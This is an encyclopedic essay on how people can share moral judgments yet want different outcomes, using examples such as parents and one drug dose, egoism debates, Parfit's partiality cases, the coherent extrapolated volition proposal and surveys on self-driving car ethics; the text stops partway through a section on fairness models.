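# Moral Agreement and the Convergence of Personal Preferences and Interests

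## What does it mean to agree about morality and still want different things?

Moral agreement is agreement about what is right, fair or good, whereas preferences converge when people come to want the same outcomes. People with the same moral views can still want incompatible things for themselves, their families or their countries, though the everyday phrase "shared values" covers both kinds of agreement. Moral philosophers have long discussed this gap, and economists encounter it when they define preferences. It has also become a practical matter for people who ask what a very advanced AI system should aim at, because one well-known proposal bases the answer on what humanity would want after long reflection.

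Suppose Ruth's daughter Mia and Daniel's son Tom are in the same hospital ward with the same infection. The hospital has one dose of the drug that cures it, half a dose would help neither child, and no more will arrive in time. The children are equally ill and equally likely to recover with the drug. When a doctor asks how the hospital should choose, both parents say it should draw lots, but each wants, more than anything, for their own child to win.

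The answer they share is a moral judgment, a view of what is right, fair or good that a person considers valid no matter who is in which position. Ruth would still think the lottery fair if Tom were her child and Mia were Daniel's, and a nurse with no child in the ward could think so too. Each parent's hope is a personal preference, something a person wants for themselves, or for their family or group because it is their own.

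Ruth can believe in the lottery as a method and still pray for a particular result, just as a football supporter can want both an honest referee and a win for her own side. Before the draw, Ruth and Daniel agree on everything the hospital has to decide. They differ only in which result they want, and further argument about fairness would not change that.

In one sense Ruth and Daniel want the same thing, since each would say "I want my child to live". Such wants are indexical, meaning that their content refers to the person who has them, as the words "I" and "my" do. The wants differ once the children are named, because Ruth wants Mia to have the dose and Daniel wants Tom to have it.

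Kant gives an example of the same thing in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. Francis I of France is supposed to have pledged to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", when both men wanted Milan. Kant was arguing against the idea that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everybody has it. He replied that if everyone acted on that desire, the result would be the opposite of harmony, because each person's will is directed at that person's own welfare. The aims of two selfish people may fit together, but only by accident.

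Ruth and Daniel, the parents, agree about what would be fair, but nothing in the story requires the two kings, Francis and Charles, to agree about who had a right to Milan. Kant's example shows that people can all want the same thing and be opposed because of it. The hospital case shows that they can remain opposed even after they agree on the moral question.

Kant also describes how a person gets from a want of this sort to a moral principle. He writes that my own happiness can become the content of a law for everyone only if I include the happiness of others. Ruth makes a similar move from "Mia should have the dose" to "each child should have an equal chance". Daniel can also accept the second claim, though Ruth still wants Mia to have the dose.

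Parents suit such a case because their partiality is both strong and respectable. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an entry on the conflict between parents' natural desire to put their own children's interests first and principles of justice that express equal concern for everyone. Many people would add that Ruth is morally permitted to favour Mia in various ways, and *Children, Partiality, and Equality* (2022) treats this kind of parental permission as a precept of commonsense morality. Under an agent-relative ethics, which gives each person aims tied to that person, the parents' opposed aims could be part of what they agree on. For now, the case only requires that both parents accept the lottery.

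### Wanting something and gaining from it

What people want may extend beyond their self-interest, so it is inaccurate to describe the parents' conflict as one between morality and self-interest. For example, Bob wants his sister not to suffer, even if he will never hear of it. If she suffers in secret, Bob does not get what he wanted, but it is much less clear that anything bad has happened to him, since he is unaware of her suffering.

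A person's preferences can differ from their interests. A person's interests are what makes their own life go better, whether or not they want it. A smoker may have an interest in stopping without wanting to. Preferences and interests would coincide only in someone who wanted nothing except their own good and was never mistaken about what that was. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) gives the example of a voter called Abigail, who can without contradiction prefer that the Republicans regain a majority in the US Senate while being rightly convinced that the result will not affect her interests, or even that a Democratic majority would be better for her.

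Not every theory of welfare separates a person's preferences from their interests. Some theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure, and others appeal to a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. On both kinds of theory, Bob is no worse off if his sister suffers and he never learns of it. But if welfare consists in getting whatever one would want with full information, her secret suffering does make him worse off, which is hard to accept. This view would also make it impossible to sacrifice one's interests for something one cared about more, since getting that thing would always count as the larger gain.

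Ruth's wish for Mia resembles Bob's. Ruth's own interests are at stake, because Mia's death would be a disaster for her, but she would want Mia to live even if she herself died before the draw. Her wish is therefore partial but not selfish. Wishes like this account for much of what divides people who agree on morality, and a theory that recognised only selfishness and morality would leave them out.

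### Ranking everything at once

Ruth has a moral view, a fierce attachment and interests of her own, and she has to act on all of them together. A total preference is a ranking of outcomes, all things considered, including self-interest, attachments and moral views.

The idea comes from the philosophy of economics. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes several meanings of "prefer". Someone who prefers yellow roses to red ones enjoys them more. A diner who prefers the soup is simply choosing it. When Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another, she was judging it better. Such a judgment may be partial or total. She might object to government provision of health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political grounds. Each is a partial evaluation. To reach a total one, she must weigh both along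 with every other consideration she thinks relevant.

Hausman holds that preferences in economics are total evaluations, because economists explain choices only by a person's preferences, beliefs and constraints. If someone's moral commitments affected her choices but were not part of her preferences, these three factors would not determine what she chose, and the explanation would fail. Her preference ranking must therefore take into account everything that bears on choice apart from beliefs and constraints. Hausman adds that the things ranked must be complete states of the world. Whether someone prefers two scoops of ice cream to one, for example, depends on how large dinner was and whether the second scoop will drip on a good suit.

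This matters in the ward because Mia getting the dose by winning the draw is a different outcome from Mia getting it because Ruth takes it from the cupboard. Suppose both parents are scrupulous, meaning they put fairness first and let love for their own child decide only between equally fair outcomes. Their rankings, with 1 as the best, then look like this:

| Outcome | Moral judgment (both parents) | Ruth's total preference | Daniel's total preference |
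|---|---|---|---|
| A draw, and Mia wins | 1 (tied) | 1 | 2 |
| A draw, and Tom wins | 1 (tied) | 2 | 1 |
| Ruth takes the dose for Mia | 3 (tied) | 3 | 4 |
| Daniel takes the dose for Tom | 3 (tied) | 4 | 3 |

The parents have the same moral beliefs and take them equally seriously, but they still disagree about which outcome is best. If Ruth were less scrupulous, she would rank her own theft above Tom's victory in the draw. Her first and last choices would stay the same however much weight she gave to fairness, because a draw that Mia wins is best in terms of both fairness and her attachment, and Daniel's theft is worst in terms of both. The parents therefore disagree about the best outcome because the moral ranking has a tie at the top, which their attachments break in different directions, and not because of weakness of will or bad faith.

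Whether the result counts as a "preference" is disputed. Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* recounts the debate. The economist Amartya Sen holds that moral commitment leads people to act on an ordering that differs from their true preferences. On his view, if Ruth could steal the dose but submits to the lottery instead, she acts against her preference. On Hausman's account she acts on it, because her preference is whatever emerges once she has weighed everything. Makins points out that both agree that people reach some compromise between self-interest and moral commitment. He also notes that someone less moved by morality than others may deserve moral criticism but can still have coherent attitudes. The choice of word hardly matters for his purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who proposes to give people what they prefer, because Sen's usage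 excludes moral commitments from preferences and Hausman's includes them.

Angner (2018) argues in *What Preferences Really Are* that economists do not and should not hold Hausman's conception of preference, and that they need no explicit definition of it at all. Hausman answers that he is describing an idealization, and that nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of all possible worlds, though people may come close when the options are few. That seems right for the parents, who face four outcomes and know very well how they feel about each. Total preference is a useful concept here whether or not economists need it.

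### When views agree and interests clash

People can agree or differ in their moral views, and their interests can fit together or clash. All four combinations are common.

| | Interests fit | Interests clash |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral views agree** | Neighbours on a private lane think that everyone who uses it should help pay for repairs, and all of them want the potholes filled. | Two finalists for one job think the selection process fair, and each needs the job. |
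| **Moral views differ** | One flatmate thinks eating meat is wrong, the other thinks it harmless but cannot digest it, and both are happy with a kitchen without meat. | A landlord thinks owners may charge what the market will bear, his tenant thinks high rents unjust, and the lease is up for renewal. |

Ruth and Daniel are in the same position as the two finalists. The landlord and the tenant are a harder case to interpret, since each holds the moral view that suits them. If they agreed on what makes a rent just, the tenant would still be better off paying less and the landlord charging more. Agreeing on principle would therefore not end their quarrel, even though they argue about principle.

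The flatmates, by contrast, get along without agreeing. Their harmony is the sort of accident Kant had in mind, and it might end if a pill fixed the second flatmate's digestion. Whether people in a household or a country get along is therefore poor evidence of whether they agree about morality.

### What "convergence" may mean

A prediction that people's values will converge could mean that they will hold the same moral beliefs, have the same motives, or rank outcomes in the same order. Evidence for one of these predictions may not be evidence for another.

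Ruth and Daniel already share the relevant moral belief, but they may not share a motive. Daniel might sincerely believe the lottery is fair and still try to bribe the pharmacist. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, separates belief from motive. It examines convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people with power come to a correct view of what is good and want to act on it. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. Internalists hold that a moral belief brings some motivation with it, so anyone who thinks stealing is wrong is at least somewhat more averse to stealing as a result. Externalists deny any necessary link. Forethought's example is a person who comes to believe that they ought to give money to charity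 but does not give it.

Internalism would narrow the gap between agreeing about morality and wanting the same things, but not close it. Internalists claim only that moral belief affects motivation when other things are equal, and other things are not equal at a child's bedside. Forethought adds that people might prefer not to learn moral facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests.

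People can share a motive and still rank outcomes differently, as the scrupulous parents do. For Ruth and Daniel to rank the outcomes alike, Ruth would have to start hoping that Tom wins, or Daniel that Mia does, or both would have to stop caring which child wins. Any of these would be a far larger change than becoming convinced that a lottery is fair. People can also share a ranking without sharing beliefs, at least over a narrow range of options, as when two flatmates both put the meatless kitchen first.

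Daniel can lose the draw, strongly wish it had gone the other way, and still say that it was fair. The simplest kind of subjectivism cannot describe what he and Ruth, the two parents, have in common. On that view, an outcome is morally better than another just if you prefer it, so Ruth and Daniel would have no moral agreement, because they prefer different outcomes. Forethought draws the consequence for society at large. People have indexical preferences, since each of them cares far more about escaping hunger personally than about hunger in general, so no future society could converge on what everyone now prefers.

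More careful subjectivists tie morality to what a person would prefer under better conditions. They usually appeal to idealized reflection, an imagined process in which a person learns the facts, weighs the arguments and comes to know themselves better. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want at the end of this process. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice.

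Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very advanced AI act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. Coherence means strong agreement that is not countered by strong disagreement. For instance, nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips but still differ on pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave their choice of toppings alone. Arbital also gives the example of two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind and no kind pleases both. It suggests finding a kind that one of them likes and the other does not much mind, and flipping a coin or doing something similar to decide who wins.

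## How can people who share one ethics have opposed aims?

Two people who accept exactly the same ethics can have opposed aims because of it, and not just because their tastes differ. This can happen when the aims in that ethics depend on who is acting. For example, parents in different families who all accept that "parents should put their own children first" will aim to put different children first.

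Let x be an outcome, i a person, and f(x, i) the value of x from i's position. Each person aims at the outcome with the highest value from their own position. Two people share an ethics when they accept the same function f for every outcome and every position. They have the same aims only if f ranks the outcomes in the same order from both their positions, and sharing f does not guarantee that.

Suppose Ann and Bill are dividing a cake with ten slices, and f(x, i) is the number of slices that person i gets in outcome x. In outcome x, Ann gets seven slices and Bill gets three, so f(x, Ann) is 7 and f(x, Bill) is 3. In outcome y, these numbers are reversed. Ann therefore aims at x and Bill aims at y, although they agree on all four numbers. Ann would also agree with Bill that y is better from his position.

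The claim that people share one ethics would be trivial if f(x, i) could stand for however much i happens to want x. Any group of people would then share a function, and a butcher and a vegetarian would have the same ethics. For f to express a moral view, a person's identity must matter only through general features, such as being a child's parent or having made a promise, and never through a name. One test is to swap two people everywhere, both in the outcome and in the position from which someone judges it, and check that the value stays the same. For example, Ann having seven slices must have the same value from Ann's position as Bill having seven has from Bill's.

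The cake function passes this test. The principle "Everyone should see to it that Ann gets the cake" would give Ann and Bill a common aim, but it fails the test and is grossly unfair. So a principle can treat everyone alike and still give them opposed aims.

### Wants about oneself

Philosophers usually take a desire to be directed at a proposition, which for David Lewis is a set of possible worlds. To want peace is to want the actual world to be one of the peaceful ones. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis argued that this account fails for desires such as wanting to be healthy or to visit Swindon. Someone who wants to be healthy wants to have a property, and in any one world some people have it and others lack it. Lewis called such attitudes *de se*, meaning "about oneself".

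He illustrated the point with two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They like their world so much that they want exactly that world, but neither much cares which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but the extra thing he wanted would not be a fact about the world. If both gods wanted this, they would still agree about what their world is like and what they want it to be like, but only one of them could get his wish.

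W. V. Quine found a similar problem in the case of a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. One possible world contains two similar cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. It is hard to say whether the cat wants or fears that world. Quine considered marking a point in each world, inside one particular cat. The cat then wants the world when the mark is in the cat on the roof, and fears it when the mark is in the other cat. A world marked this way is called a centred world. According to Lewis, decision theory needs very little change to accommodate such wants, because it can assign utilities to the inhabitants of worlds instead of to whole worlds. The function f(x, i) has the same form, with x as the world and i as the mark.

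Lewis also discusses John Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Hume believed that he was Hume too, so in one sense the two men share a belief, although Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. If Heimson persuades his psychiatrist, they share a belief in another sense. Both think that Heimson is Hume, but the psychiatrist does not think that he himself is Hume.

People's wants can also match in either of these ways. Fathers who each want their own child to thrive want the same thing in the sense in which Heimson and Hume believe the same thing. A father and his child's grandmother want the same thing in the sense in which Heimson agrees with the psychiatrist, since both want that particular child to thrive. If only one school place is left, the grandmother will want it to go to his child, while the other fathers will want it for their own.

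In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) objected to Lewis's version on the grounds that many of our desires rank outcomes in which we do not exist. For example, someone might wish never to have been born and still hope that the world without them would be happy. A centred world has to be centred on one of its inhabitants, and here the person with the desire is not one of them. The function f(x, i) avoids the problem as long as i is the person judging, who need not exist in x.

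### Where the self comes in

It is easy to write the letter i, but harder to explain how it gets into a creature's values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, raised this question in a short online post. Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, described three ways to design a selfish agent:

- It could value its own perceptions, such as a reward signal.
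- It could contain, from the moment of its creation, a detailed description of itself, and value whatever is good for the individual who fits that description.
- It could begin by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who had not made the same observation.

Humans are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves, so Dai thought that the built-in description could not explain human selfishness. The other two designs are unstable, because an agent of either type would have reason to change its own values. A comment under the post gives the example of an egoist who cares only about its own perceptions and is about to be copied. After the copying, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks it is equally likely to end up as either copy, it can expect one unit on average if the chooser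 is generous, but only half a unit if the chooser is selfish. Since the chooser will be an egoist and take the single unit for itself, the original egoist would want to stop being an egoist before it is copied.

Another commenter doubted that a selfish agent needs any description of itself, because a pointer would be enough. A file address stored on one computer points to different data when moved to another. Similarly, every human brain could contain the instruction "look after this one", and "this one" would refer to whoever's brain it was in. This seems to me the most natural reading of f(x, i), since the instruction is the same in every brain but the aims differ.

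The pointer does not settle what people should do about their selfishness once they understand it. Dai asked whether they should freeze their selfish values as they are or rewind them to an earlier state, but he reached no conclusion. An agent that began by caring about everyone would no longer be selfish if it rewound its values to before its first observation.

### Everyone for themselves

Universal ethical egoism is the view that each person morally ought to do whatever best serves their own interests. If w(x, i) is how well i's life goes in outcome x, then egoism is f(x, i) = w(x, i). It is the clearest example of a shared ethics with opposed aims, and several philosophers have argued that it is inconsistent.

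Brian Medlin made the best-known argument of this kind in 1957. *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (Hauptli, 2013) quotes much of it. Medlin first set aside two positions that people might confuse with universal egoism. One is individual egoism, the attitude of someone who looks after only himself and thinks that other people should look after him too. This fails the swapping test, and Medlin regarded it as contempt for morality. The other is the belief that everyone should pursue their own interests because this will make everyone happier. Medlin thought that people who believe this are probably utilitarians without realising it. Their common aim is the general happiness.

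Medlin argued against people who think that everyone ought to pursue their own interests and that no deeper principle explains why. He believed that nobody can prove an ultimate moral principle, and that people who assert one are expressing their own wants and trying to produce similar wants in others. If Brian preaches egoism to Tom, Dick and Harry, he expresses a want to come out on top himself and indifference to the other three. He also expresses a want for Tom to come out on top and indifference to himself, and so on for Dick and Harry. Nobody can act on all of these wants at once. Medlin called them inconsistent rather than contradictory, and concluded that a principle expressing them could not guide anyone's conduct.

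Jesse Kalin replied to Medlin that believing someone ought to do something does not commit you to wanting them to do it. Pojman, in *Egoism and Altruism*, accepts this reply and illustrates it with chess. You can see that your opponent ought to move her bishop and hope she does not notice. Likewise, Brian can believe that Tom ought to try to win, because winning is best from Tom's position, while wanting what is best from his own. Medlin's argument works only if Brian must want what is best from every position at once.

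John Hospers suggested a different reply, that the egoist might want each person to *try* to come out on top, as an impartial spectator at a game might. This is consistent, but Hospers allowed that it may be a diluted form of egoism. Wanting a good contest is also not quite the same aim as wanting to win. Kalin's reply is better because it leaves Brian with his original aim.

A similar objection concerns two people, A and B, who would each benefit from going to a hockey game with only one seat left. According to the egoist, each ought to go, which seems to recommend the impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the egoist's reply that egoism contains no neutral ranking of outcomes. There is a value for A and a value for B, but no further value for both attending.

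A critic might say that the chess example is misleading, because "ought" in chess is advice about how to win. Perhaps one person cannot have a moral duty to stop another from doing theirs. Richmond Campbell argued along these lines in 1972, and Tilley (2023) reconstructs his argument in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*. If egoism is true, there can be situations in which one person ought to do something and another ought to prevent it. Campbell thought it self-evident that if two people each ought to do something in the same situation, it must be logically possible for both to do what they ought. Nobody can do a thing that someone else has prevented, so he concluded that egoism is false.

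Tilley answers with a story about a climber called Mel. If Mel reaches the top of a mountain, his mother will give two million dollars to good charities. Nell could stop him by stealing his equipment, and then Mel's father, who worries about his safety, would give thirty million. Mel knows that Nell will not do this, so his choice is between two million for charity and nothing, and he ought to climb. Nell's choice is between thirty million and two million, so she ought to stop him. Utilitarians and many others would accept both judgments. If Campbell's argument refuted egoism, it would also refute act utilitarianism, and that is hard to believe.

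Mel and Nell could have the same aim. Both might think the thirty-million-dollar outcome is best, but Mel cannot bring it about by himself. Their duties conflict only because each controls a different part of the situation. If one of them controlled everything, the conflict would disappear, whereas two egoists would still disagree about which outcome to bring about.

These arguments do not show that egoism is inconsistent. Whether it counts as a morality is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion that a moral theory must supply one neutral ranking for everyone to follow when interests conflict. Under that requirement, moral agreement would guarantee a common ranking by definition. But the ordinary belief that parents should favour their own children would then not be a moral belief, which seems worse than letting egoism count as a morality.

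### Looking after one's own

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished moral theories that give everyone common aims from those that give different people different aims. A theory of the first kind might give everyone the aim that children are well cared for. If a theory instead gives parents the aim that their own children are well cared for, Ruth's aim is that Mia is well cared for, and Daniel's is that Tom is. Common-sense morality includes many aims that differ between people in this way. People who hold it may care more about their children than about themselves, so they are not egoists, but their aims can conflict just as egoists' aims do.

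Parfit also showed that people with such aims can do badly even by their own standards. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each have a free afternoon to teach a child. Each can give a benefit of 1 to their own child or a benefit of 2 to the other's, perhaps because each is good at the subject the other's child finds hard. They cannot talk beforehand. Both believe a parent should count a benefit to their own child three times as much as the same benefit to someone else's.

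| What they do | Mia gets | Tom gets | Value from Ruth's position | Value from Daniel's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each teaches their own child | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Each teaches the other's child | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Both teach Mia | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Both teach Tom | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If Daniel teaches Mia, Ruth gets a value of 9 if she also teaches Mia and 8 if she teaches Tom. If Daniel teaches Tom, she gets 4 if she teaches Mia and 3 if she teaches Tom. So she should teach Mia whatever Daniel does, and for the same reason Daniel should teach Tom. When both parents do what their ethics requires, each child gets 1 instead of the 2 each could have had, which both parents think is worse. The same thing happens whenever parents count their own child's benefit more than twice as much as another child's.

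Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if people achieve the aims it gives them less well when everyone successfully follows it. He did not think this refuted egoism as a theory of individual rationality, because such a theory is not meant as a code for a group. Morality is meant as such a code, so he thought common-sense morality was flawed by its own standards. He proposed that in these cases everyone should do what would best achieve everyone's moral aims, which here means teaching each other's children.

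Defenders of parental partiality can accept much of this. If Ruth and Daniel could talk, they could promise to swap, and common-sense morality already includes a duty to keep promises. Parfit's argument gives partial people a good reason to cooperate, but it does not give them the same aims. His revision works because both parents prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1), but Ruth would still most like Mia to get both lessons, and Daniel would still most like Tom to get both. When there is only one dose of a drug, no alternative is better for both parents, so the revision does not help.

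### Permission to favour oneself

Aims can conflict even if everyone ranks outcomes impartially. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that people are always permitted to bring about the best outcome but not always required to, because each person may give extra weight to their own concerns, up to a limit. He called this permission an agent-centred prerogative.

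In a simple version of the prerogative, you may give up to three times as much weight to what is at stake for you. Suppose that Ruth has savings that would do 10 units of good for her family or 25 for strangers. Three times 10 is 30, which is more than 25, so she may keep the money. If the strangers would gain 40 units, she would have to give it to them. She is always allowed to give it away, since the prerogative never requires anyone to favour themselves.

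Now suppose that the last place on a swimming course would do 10 units of good for Mia and 12 for Tom. Ruth and Daniel agree that it would be better for Tom to have it. Daniel may try to get the place for Tom, but Ruth may still try to get it for Mia, because she may count Mia's 10 units as 30, which is more than 12. They agree that both of them are acting permissibly, but they still compete. Their ethics permits Ruth to act on her existing wish to get Mia the place, but doesn't require her to have that wish.

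Shelly Kagan objected that this kind of permission allows too much. If Ruth may favour a gain of 10 to her family over a gain of 25 to strangers, the same calculation seems to let her impose a loss of 25 on strangers to gain 10 for her family. A rule against harming people could prevent this, but such rules are usually agent-relative too, because they forbid me to harm anyone myself, even to prevent two other people from causing similar harm. Adding one would therefore introduce another source of different aims.

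### Accepting a judgment without acting on it

So far Ruth and Daniel have acted as their ethics permits or requires. People can also accept a moral judgment and fail to act on it, because they want something else more. How far this is possible depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation.

Internalists hold that a moral belief always brings some motivation with it. They can point out that if someone called eating meat terribly wrong but felt no reluctance to eat it, we might well doubt that they meant it. Michael Smith argued that internalism also explains why a good person's motives change when their moral beliefs do. If you persuade such a person that they should vote for the other party, they become motivated to do so. Externalists can explain this by supposing that good people have a general desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith replied that this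 gives good people the wrong motive, because they care directly about their friends and about justice, not just about doing whatever is right.

Externalists appeal to people who seem to make sincere moral judgments without caring about them. One example is the amoralist, who knows what is wrong but is indifferent to it. Another is someone with severe depression who still believes they should help a friend but no longer feels any inclination to. Many internalists, including Smith, respond by limiting their claim to people who are practically rational. On this view, a moral judgment motivates you insofar as you are rational, so the depressed person is not a counterexample. The limited claim is easier to defend, but it supports fewer conclusions about actual people, who are often irrational.

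Whether people who share an ethics also share aims depends more on how strongly their moral beliefs motivate them than on whether those beliefs always motivate them to some degree. Suppose that Nadia and her brother Omar inherit a painting, and both believe that they ought to give it to the town museum. On their shared moral scale, giving it to the museum is worth 10, and letting either sibling keep it is worth 4. On each sibling's personal scale, keeping the painting is worth 10 and the other outcomes are worth nothing. Let m be the weight of the moral scale in each sibling's total, and 1 − m the weight of the personal scale.

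If m is 0.3, Nadia assigns a total value of 3 to the museum having the painting, 8.2 to keeping it herself, and 1.2 to Omar keeping it. She therefore wants it for herself, and Omar likewise wants it for himself. If m is 0.7, the values are 7, 5.8 and 2.8, so both prefer to give it to the museum. But if the museum turned the painting down, they would be rivals again. Internalism, even without the restriction to rational people, implies only that m is above zero. Their rankings become identical only when m reaches 1.

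### When agreement does give common aims

People who share an ethics will have common aims if it is agent-neutral, complete and fully motivating. It is agent-neutral if f(x, i) is the same for every person i, so we can write it as V(x). It is complete if V compares every pair of outcomes and the ethics leaves no choice to personal preference. It is fully motivating if each person's total preference, their ranking with everything counted, is the same as the ranking by V. Everyone then prefers the outcome with the higher V and is indifferent between outcomes with equal V.

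If any one of these conditions fails, people who share an ethics can have opposed aims. Egoism and parental partiality are not agent-neutral. Scheffler's theory has a neutral ranking of outcomes but leaves some choices to the individual. Nadia and Omar share a neutral and complete view about the painting, but it does not fully motivate them. People can still have the same aim when a condition fails, as Nadia and Omar do when m is 0.7, but their shared ethics does not guarantee it.

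Full motivation requires more than putting morality first, which the scrupulous parents in the hospital already do. They would also have to stop caring which child won the draw, and it is not obvious that we should want that of parents.

Impartial consequentialists think that the true ethics is at least agent-neutral. On the simplest version of their view, the value of an outcome is the sum of how well everyone's life goes in it, no matter who is judging. One argument for this, from Thomas Nagel, is that my reason to relieve my pain seems to be how bad it feels, not that it is mine. Your pain feels bad too, so I also have a reason to relieve yours. Another argument is that favouring oneself is arbitrary. If someone cared only about the welfare of people with blue eyes, we would ask them to justify it, and we could ask the same of someone who cared only about their own welfare.

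Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add an evolutionary argument. Believing that we should favour ourselves would have helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not it was true, so the fact that it seems true to us is poor evidence that it is. Believing that we should be impartially concerned for everyone would not have helped them in the same way, so the fact that this seems true may be better evidence.

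Henry Sidgwick thought that the distinction between one individual and another was real and fundamental, and that he was concerned with his own existence in a way he was not concerned with other people's. He did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not matter to a rational person's ultimate aim. This does not settle the question, because utilitarians also believe that people are distinct but deny that anything follows about whose welfare should count. C. D. Broad more usefully pointed out that a person can think equally pleasant experiences equally good, whoever has them, and still think that each of us is properly concerned only with our own. A parent could make a similar claim about children.

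I think Nagel's argument shows that other people's pain gives us some reason to act, but it does not show that the reason is equally strong for everyone. Ruth can agree that Tom's pain gives her a reason to help him and still believe that Mia's gives her a stronger one. Critics of the evolutionary argument have replied that natural selection would have favoured concern for one's family rather than pure egoism. This reply may help the egoist, but it makes things worse for Ruth, because concern for one's family is what she is trying to defend.

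Consequentialism may also fail to give people common aims because, even if it is true, it may be better for people not to be fully motivated by it. Parfit gives the example of Clare, who benefits her own child when she could give a much greater benefit to a stranger. On the consequentialist view she acts wrongly. But she does so because she loves her child, and it may be better on the whole for parents to have such love, even though it sometimes leads them to act wrongly. A consequentialist could therefore hope that Ruth and Daniel go on loving their own children most, even though this will sometimes make them rivals.

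## How far do moral judgments and personal wants come apart in practice?

We can imagine parents who accept a fair lottery but hope for opposite results, but measuring how far real people's wants depart from their moral judgments takes an experiment. The experimenter has to learn both what people think is right and what they want or do for themselves, preferably with real stakes. Psychologists and economists have tried this with car crashes, lawsuits, dull chores and small sums of money.

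### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

The best-known numbers come from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. *Science* published a later version in 2016. Respondents imagined a self-driving car that had to either stay on course and kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

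In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median rating for the most moral way to program such cars was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). Approval depended heavily on the number of lives saved. In the second survey, an average of 23% of respondents approved of killing the passenger to save only one pedestrian.

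Another survey asked 259 people to imagine that someone else, such as a family member, was in the car with them. Even when it was a relative, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale on average. They also rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. These figures are ratings, not percentages of people who would buy each car. Still, the same people judged the car that minimised deaths to be more moral and preferred the one that protected its passengers for themselves.

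In one survey, 267 people answered three questions by dividing 100 points among several ways of programming a self-driving car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to own, but only 33 as a car to buy. People may want others to own such cars out of self-interest rather than moral concern, because anyone who crosses a road is safer if other people's cars spare pedestrians.

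Bonnefon and his co-authors called this a social dilemma, in which each person is tempted to leave the sacrifice to everyone else. A common remedy is a law that binds everybody, but the respondents did not want one. When 376 people rated their agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice, the average was below the midpoint in every scenario. It was highest for self-driving cars that would save ten lives, where the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from 33 to 46 out of 100. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. A law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it kept people from switching to cars that have fewer accidents.

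People can think it admirable for a passenger to die for ten strangers without thinking that anyone has to, so it need not be odd for them to oppose a law that requires what they think is most moral. If Scheffler is right that we may give extra weight to our own concerns, someone who thinks the sacrifice is admirable but optional and buys the protective car is not acting against their moral views. The respondents judged which option was *more* moral, so their answers do not distinguish this buyer from one who feels guilty about the purchase.

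A different criticism is that the surveys showed people only one side of the crash. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that everyone who buys a car is also sometimes a pedestrian. In one of their experiments, 300 people read about a crash involving either themselves or a stranger. Some read that this person was the passenger, and others that the person could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. All of them rated how morally appropriate each of two cars was and divided an imaginary £50,000 between the cars. Among participants given both perspectives, the gap between moral judgments and buying decisions disappeared, and they were willing to spend more on the car that minimised deaths.

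This shows how much the answers depend on the position people imagine themselves in, but car buyers may still face a conflict. My car's programming affects me mainly when I am inside it. When I am on foot, I depend on the programming of other people's cars, which I do not choose. Telling buyers that they might be standing in front of the car they are buying gives them a selfish reason to want one that swerves, but most buyers have little such reason. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) also found that people made fewer choices that minimised deaths when they were personally involved in the crash.

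### Three explanations

Someone who calls one thing right and chooses another may be in a stable conflict, where she sincerely continues to believe a certain share is fair but wants more. Or she may have a self-serving bias that has shifted her judgment of what is fair towards what suits her. Or her stated judgment may be cheap talk, which she would drop if keeping to it meant giving anything up.

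The economists Alexander Cappelen, Bertil Tungodden and colleagues used a model in 2007 that makes the first two easier to tell apart. Suppose a person divides a sum X and keeps y of it. Let m be the amount she thinks it would be fair to keep, and b the weight she gives to fairness. In a simple form of the model, she chooses y to maximise

y − b(y − m)² / 2X.

The first term is her gain, and the second is a penalty that grows faster the further she departs from what she thinks is fair. Her best choice is y = m + X/b, if this is no more than X.

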